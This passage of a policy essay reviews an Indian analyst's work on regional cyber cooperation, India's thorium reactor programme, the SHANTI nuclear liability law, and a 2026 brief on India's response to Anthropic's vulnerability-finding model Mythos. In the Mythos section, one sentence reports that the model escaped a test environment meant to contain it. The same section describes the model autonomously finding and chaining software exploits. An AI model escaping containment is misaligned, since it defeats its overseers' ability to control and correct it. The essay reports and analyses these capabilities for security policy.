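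A consensus rule would reassure India and Pakistan, but it would let either of them block the advisory body. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation already decides unanimously, and its leaders held no summit in the decade after 2014. Sharma's scheme would probably have to begin without Pakistan, among countries such as India, Nepal, Bangladesh and Bhutan. According to CSDR, the fellowship for which he wrote the proposal draws its researchers from those four countries. India and Pakistan could start with something smaller, such as a contact point for reporting scams and ransomware, which would not require either to accuse the other.

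### Thorium and the three-stage programme

India has little uranium but a lot of thorium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction until it has absorbed neutrons and turned into uranium-233. In 1954 the physicist Homi Bhabha presented a three-stage programme to use it. First, pressurised heavy water reactors run on natural uranium and leave plutonium in their used fuel. Fast breeder reactors then run on that plutonium and produce more fuel than they consume. Finally, reactors run on thorium and the uranium-233 made from it. A government research centre estimates that India's thorium could supply 358,000 gigawatt-years of electricity, enough to run 100 gigawatts of nuclear plants for more than 3,500 years.

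Seventy years later, India has mastered only the first stage. Its prototype breeder reactor started a controlled chain reaction on 6 April 2026, according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, Tamil Nadu attains First Criticality* (2026). The reactor was originally due to begin operating in 2010, and its estimated cost has more than doubled, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026).

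Sharma therefore wants India to use thorium without waiting for the later stages of its three-stage programme. He argued for this in two Moneycontrol columns in 2025, one prompted by a Chinese thorium reactor. He would keep the programme but also try other designs, such as molten salt reactors, which use liquid salt instead of water as a coolant. He told ThePrint that the programme had largely served its other purpose, supplying plutonium for nuclear weapons.

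In November 2025 Chinese scientists announced that their molten salt reactor had converted thorium into usable fuel. An official at India's Department of Atomic Energy replied that India should not base its progress on that of other countries. Anil Kakodkar, a former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, holds a view closer to Sharma's. He would continue with the three stages but use thorium sooner, together with enriched uranium. But ThePrint notes that India lacks the facilities to build a molten salt reactor. The Chinese reactor is tiny, at 2 megawatts, so it doesn't show that thorium can produce electricity at a competitive price.

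Sharma recommends considering a fuel developed by the American company Clean Core Thorium Energy that mixes thorium with lightly enriched uranium and could work in India's existing reactors. It would bring thorium into use years earlier, but India might then depend on foreign suppliers for both the fuel design and the enriched uranium. Bhabha's programme aimed to avoid that kind of dependence, and Sharma warns against it in his work on technology denial.

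### The SHANTI Act

In December 2025 India replaced its two main nuclear laws, the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 and the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010, with a single law, the SHANTI Act. Sharma analysed it the following month in an issue brief, *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability*.

He welcomes the end of the state's monopoly on running nuclear plants. Indian companies and joint ventures can now build, own and operate them with a government licence and a safety authorisation from the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board. He also approves of giving the regulator a basis in an act of Parliament, which it had lacked since its creation in 1983. The state keeps control of enrichment, used fuel and heavy water, and of mining uranium and thorium above a set grade. Sharma finds the case for reserving thorium mining weak, because the restriction hampers rare earth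 extraction while China dominates that market. He suggests that the government look into licensing private companies to mine thorium.

The operator of a plant remains primarily liable for an accident. The law now caps this liability according to the reactor's size, and the highest cap has doubled from 15 billion to 30 billion rupees, or about $330 million. That cap applies only to reactors producing more than 3,600 megawatts of heat. A reactor turns roughly a third of its heat into electricity, so India's own design, which generates 700 megawatts of electricity, falls well below that threshold.

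Sharma criticises two other changes as a dilution of liability. Under the 2010 law, an operator that had paid compensation could recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. The new law removes that right, though an operator can still write it into a contract. The old law also let victims seek compensation from operators under other Indian laws, and Sharma concludes that they no longer can.

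Defenders of the supplier change have a good practical argument, which is that a right to sue suppliers is of little use if they never build a plant. India gained access to foreign reactors in 2008, but worries about liability helped keep American and French companies from selling it any. The change also brings India into line with the international Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage. The government says India needs a modern legal framework to reach 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047, and Sharma had called in May 2025 for changes to the liability law to attract private companies.

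Critics of the change can point to the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster, after which many Indians concluded that a foreign company had escaped paying for the harm it caused. The contracts Sharma mentions may not help much, because a supplier with few competitors can refuse to accept liability. Cost was another obstacle to imports. ThePrint reports that a recent American reactor cost $15 per watt, compared with about $2 for a Chinese one.

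Sharma's more serious criticism is that the supplier argument does not justify removing victims' other legal options, since a foreign manufacturer can be protected without also protecting the operator. He adds that the total compensation available for an accident has not risen, although the Fukushima clean-up in Japan has cost many billions of dollars. In a major accident, the victims or Indian taxpayers would bear most of the loss.

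Sharma recommends building more pressurised heavy water reactors, both large and small, because India already knows how to make them. He also wants India to pursue other reactor designs and solve the problem of storing highly radioactive waste. A year earlier, in his column on COP29, he argued that nuclear energy would grow only if deep underground repositories were built. The 2047 target makes the waste problem more urgent, because India has nearly 9 gigawatts today and would have to add the equivalent of a 700-megawatt reactor about every two months to meet it.

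## Powerful AI as a cybersecurity problem, 2026

In October 2025, Sharma wrote two short posts for Takshashila about AI rules. In *Why EU's norm startup is struggling* (2025), he argues that the European Union could shape technology worldwide only because the US government and big American companies reluctantly went along. In August 2025, Donald Trump threatened tariffs and chip restrictions against countries that regulate American tech companies. Sharma expects the EU to have trouble spreading its rules, including the AI Act, unless it builds technological strength at home. *Meity's yet another definitional stretch* (2025) discusses draft Indian rules that would require large social media platforms to label synthetic content. Sharma accepts the need for labels but finds the definition of synthetic content too broad. It covers realistic content "modified or altered using a computer resource",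 which could include a photo with a filter or a video with added sound. The amended rules came into force on 20 February 2026, according to Mondaq.

Sharma turned to AI as a security threat in May 2026, in a policy brief with two Takshashila colleagues, *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery* (Goswami, Das and Sharma, 2026). The brief responds to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model that finds vulnerabilities. It recommends that India get early access to Mythos, set up a task force on such models and work more with other countries. The names are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who wrote which part.

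### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April 2026 and decided not to release it to the public. In controlled tests, the model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, and worked out how to exploit it without human help. The flaw let an attacker run programs remotely on someone else's machine. Mythos also found several "zero-days", flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. During testing, it also escaped an environment meant to contain it.

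Goswami and colleagues think Mythos matters mainly because it removes the need for expertise. Earlier models helped skilled hackers work faster. With Mythos, Anthropic engineers who had no formal security training could look for flaws overnight and have a working attack by morning. The model can also combine separate flaws into a single attack, which people find difficult because they can't keep as much code in mind.

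Some of the evidence comes from outside Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. No model could complete such tasks before April 2025. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, reports that Mythos found more than 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier Anthropic model had found 22 in a similar study. These results show that Mythos is much better than earlier models at finding flaws, but they don't show how well it would do against a power company whose staff were watching the network.

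Anthropic gave the model to about 50 companies, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, through Project Glasswing so that they could find and patch flaws before attackers used them. Goswami and colleagues describe the group as entirely American, which left India, whose critical infrastructure serves 1.4 billion people, without the model. NASSCOM, India's main IT industry association, had asked Anthropic to include Indian companies.

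In a side note, they also write that Anthropic may have restricted the model partly as "fear-based marketing", because customers outside the US would pay a high premium once it was sold more widely. They offer no evidence for this. Even if they are right, the test results would still be a reason for India to prepare.

### India's cyber agencies

Three bodies share most of the responsibility for India's cyber security. CERT-In, the computer emergency response team under the IT ministry, takes reports of breaches, issues warnings, coordinates responses and carries out audits. It handled more than 2.9 million incidents in 2025. The National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC) protects systems in sectors such as power, banking, telecoms and health. It is part of a technical intelligence agency and ultimately reports to the prime minister's office.

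The National Cyber Security Coordinator, who works in the National Security Council Secretariat, connects the agencies but cannot give them orders. Goswami and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. They say all three bodies had too little power and capacity even before Mythos, though they give few details about the other two. Their proposals suggest that NCIIPC relies too much on periodic audits and that the government has too few AI experts of its own.

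CERT-In had already recognised the problem in an advisory of 26 April 2026, which told organisations to assume that attackers could exploit any newly disclosed critical flaw in widely used software within hours, not weeks. Annual audits do little to protect against attacks that fast.

### The causal loop diagram

Goswami and colleagues use a causal loop diagram to show how attackers with Mythos would affect India. Arrows connect the elements, with a plus sign where two elements change in the same direction and a minus sign where they change in opposite directions. Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a loop.

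The number of minus signs in a loop determines its type, because each one reverses the direction of a change. A loop with no minus signs, or an even number of them, is reinforcing because an increase comes back as a further increase. An odd number makes the loop balancing, since an increase comes back as a decrease.

In their reinforcing loop, attackers who have Mythos find flaws faster and so break into more Indian systems. The break-ins give them more resources, which they use to find more flaws.

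The balancing loop is supposed to limit this. Faster patching and other security measures reduce the rate at which attackers discover flaws, which reduces break-ins. But the loop also needs an arrow from break-ins back to patching, and the written explanation doesn't include one. Most likely, break-ins alarm defenders into patching faster. That arrow would have a plus sign, so the loop would have only one minus sign and be balancing. Break-ins could also slow patching, for instance if a ransomware attack kept the engineers who do the patching busy for weeks. The loop would then have two minus signs and be reinforcing, with each attack making the next one easier.

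Goswami and colleagues describe another route to faster patching. Attackers' access to Mythos would push India to seek access too, make the task force more active and increase international cooperation. This route doesn't close the loop either, because no step in it affects whether attackers have Mythos.

The minus sign between patching and discovery is also doubtful. Patching reduces the stock of flaws that attackers can use, but it doesn't stop them from finding more. If attackers found ten flaws a month in Indian systems and operators patched eight, the stock would still grow by two a month. A better diagram would put this stock between discovery and break-ins, with discovery adding to it and patching subtracting from it.

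Patching could eventually slow discovery if defenders fixed so many flaws that few were left to find. In the short run it can help attackers, because a published patch shows them where the flaw was, and they can attack anyone who hasn't installed it. The diagram also shows discovery as something only attackers do, whereas India wants Mythos so that defenders can discover more flaws.

Goswami and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, generate the causal loop diagram from their draft, then heavily edited it. The diagram illustrates their recommendations but doesn't independently support them.

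### Access through foreign companies' offices

The first recommendation is that India use its Global Capability Centres, the more than 2,100 offices that multinationals run there, as leverage to secure early access to Mythos. Many of these offices belong to Glasswing members. A cyberattack that cut off a city's electricity would disrupt the centres there and could hurt their clients in Southeast Asia and Europe. Indian infrastructure companies also use Glasswing members' hardware and software. The members therefore have their own reasons to want India protected, and India could share with them any flaws it found.

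This is more a shared interest than leverage, because India could not threaten the centres without harming itself. Glasswing members could also partly protect their Indian offices by fixing their own products and sending the updates to Indian customers. India's better argument is the software written specifically for its power companies and government departments, which foreign companies have little reason to check.

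Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reported on 6 June, citing unnamed sources, that a single-digit number of Indian government and private organisations already had access to Mythos. Anthropic had just added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing.

Less than a week later, the US government issued its order against foreign users. It covered foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside and outside the US, and Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The Wire quoted Anthropic as saying that its other models were unaffected. The reports of Indian access were about Mythos Preview, so it is unclear whether the Indian organisations lost access. Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by 1 July,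 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

The Indian government was still negotiating that month. S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said US export restrictions remained a hurdle, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). This seems to conflict with the June report that government bodies already had Mythos, unless a few agencies had it and CERT-In did not.

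CERT-In had access to Mythos by early November, six months after the brief. The EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing Mythos 5 in September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Indian officials said CERT-In would start slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem", the Free Press Journal reported in *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*.

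Goswami and colleagues were right to expect Washington to help set the terms of access. But the leverage they proposed was mainly over American companies, and in June the US government overrode the company that makes the model. The Free Press Journal's report doesn't mention the capability centres, so there is no sign that the centres helped.

### A task force that can only advise

Goswami and colleagues also want a Frontier AI Models Cybersecurity Task Force in the National Cyber Security Coordinator's office. It would track AI systems that could be used for attacks, assess how adversaries might use them and write response plans for infrastructure operators. Members would include AI researchers and people from private companies. Until it had access to Mythos, the task force would work with Claude Security, a product based on one of Anthropic's less restricted models.

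They keep the remit narrow so that India doesn't end up with another permanent body it can't staff. For the same reason, the task force would only make recommendations to the coordinator. But the coordinator can't give orders either, so an urgent warning would pass through two offices, neither of which could make a power company act. This is a serious weakness if attackers need only hours.

Their proposal for NCIIPC would do more about speed. NCIIPC would continuously monitor critical infrastructure through a central platform that analyses threats using live data from government systems and the networks that control physical equipment. The brief doesn't estimate the cost or say whether operators would have to take part.

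A column in ThePrint argued in April that India's response should begin "not with a committee, but with a phone call". In June, Rishabh Raj (2026), writing in Hindi for Business Standard, reported that the government planned a unified command centre, a stronger body than a committee, to deal with threats from models such as Mythos. Two officials said the centre would also ensure that new security measures were in place by set deadlines. Aryan (2026), in *Unified Command To Tackle AI Threats*, quoted the view that the government "has to act as one unit" because the threat would soon grow.

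Like the brief, the plan aims to bring the agencies together, but a body that enforces deadlines needs powers that Goswami and colleagues chose not to give theirs. It is unclear whether the government has set up the centre.

### Sharing flaws and writing standards

The third recommendation is for India to work more with other countries. India would ask for clauses in its technology agreements with the US, the UK, Australia and the EU on sharing information about AI's cyber capabilities. It would also push Quad members to share the flaws they find using AI, which would extend Sharma's 2025 proposal for the group.

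India would also participate more in bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Influence there depends on individual engineers who draft standards, lead working groups and build software that implements them. India's formal presence consists of individual memberships in a few working groups, held through a government telecoms centre. Goswami and colleagues worry that future rules for how powerful AI models interact with the internet may not suit India. They want India to train security researchers and protocol designers and to stop treating standards as a matter of prestige.

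This is sensible advice for the long term, but it would do little about the immediate danger. The flaws that Mythos found in FreeBSD and Firefox were in particular programs, and someone has to fix each program. Sharing information about flaws would help sooner. The US, where Mythos comes from, is the hardest partner to persuade.

The need for such cooperation has grown since May. According to Aditya Goswamy (2026) in *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace*, India has disclosed its first cyber incident carried out by an AI agent. Goswamy treats the response as an early test of whether India and the US can manage the risks of advanced AI together.

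### Other answers to Mythos

In *#156 Mythos*, an issue of the newsletter Technopolitik, Sridhar Krishna argues that Anthropic should release Mythos with restrictions. Krishna says that limiting the model to the largest companies leaves small businesses and developing countries exposed, along with open-source developers who could use it to repair old code. Krishna also argues that others will build similar models anyway, perhaps in secret, and that defenders need time to prepare. Holding the model back, Krishna adds, slows medical and energy research and prevents scientists from checking Anthropic's claims. The last point is weaker than the others, since the UK institute tested Mythos without a public release.

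Krishna suggests verifying users' identities, giving them different levels of access and setting firm limits on what the model will produce. Goswami and colleagues doubt that such limits are feasible. A request to find a flaw can look the same whether the person asking means to fix it or exploit it, which would leave much depending on the identity checks. Tiered access would benefit India, but it would also help any attacker who got past those checks.

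Bharath Reddy, who also reviewed the brief, and Shobhankita Reddy instead suggested in the Indian Express that India use existing AI models for defence, including open-source ones, and train people to decide which of the many flaws matter most. Goswami and colleagues mention this proposal in a side note, but it has held up at least as well as their own first recommendation. While India waited for Mythos, CERT-In set up a "war room" to test code with other models. Krishnan gave a rough official estimate that 60–70% of the testing could be done this way, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), but a news report ten days later gave the same figure as the share of Mythos's capabilities that the other models had.

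The government has also trained more people. CERT-In's exercises drew 1,470 participants from 345 organisations, and the agency has a certification programme in AI security, according to *India fortifies cyber defences against AI-driven threats, says MoS Jitin Prasada* (2026).

Others thought the alarm was exaggerated. Prakash (2026), in *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*, argued that relying on proprietary models for national security was an unacceptable supply-chain risk and that India might be safer with more open-source resources. The results from Firefox and the UK tests make it hard to dismiss Mythos as hype, but the June order confirmed Prakash's warning about supply.

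The same risk led some Indian commentators to call for India to have its own frontier model, one as capable as the best in the world. Before the June order, The Core pointed out that the US already restricted chip exports and could do the same with advanced AI. IMPRI, an Indian think tank, published a comparison of America's position to its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. After the order, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) described proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year. In July, Krishnan said India had "no other option" but to build domestic capacity, according to The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026).

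An Indian frontier model would remove the dependence on Washington, but it would take years and many imported chips. Goswami and colleagues propose a smaller project, in which the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, would pay open-source developers to build defensive tools suited to Indian infrastructure, ideally with the EU. They admit that the tools might not match the best models but think they would give India options.

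The brief also warns that attackers can use a highly capable open-weight model without safeguards, since anyone can download it. Sharma's earlier case for open technology largely omitted this risk. No one can cut off India's access to such a model, but that also makes it impossible to cut off a criminal's. The brief doesn't say how capable a model would have to be for this danger to outweigh the benefit, which India would need to know before funding open tools that approached Mythos in capability.

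### Finding flaws and fixing them

All three recommendations are meant to speed up patching, but finding more flaws doesn't do this by itself, because someone still has to fix each one. By June, Glasswing's first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic figures that Rediff reported.

CERT-In could face a backlog of its own now that it has Mythos. The agency can report a flaw in widely used software, but the maintainers have to write the patch and each operator has to install it. Goswami and colleagues say little about who would do this work in India or pay for it.

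A backlog would also make the Reddys' advice more valuable, because India would need trained people to decide which flaws operators should fix first.
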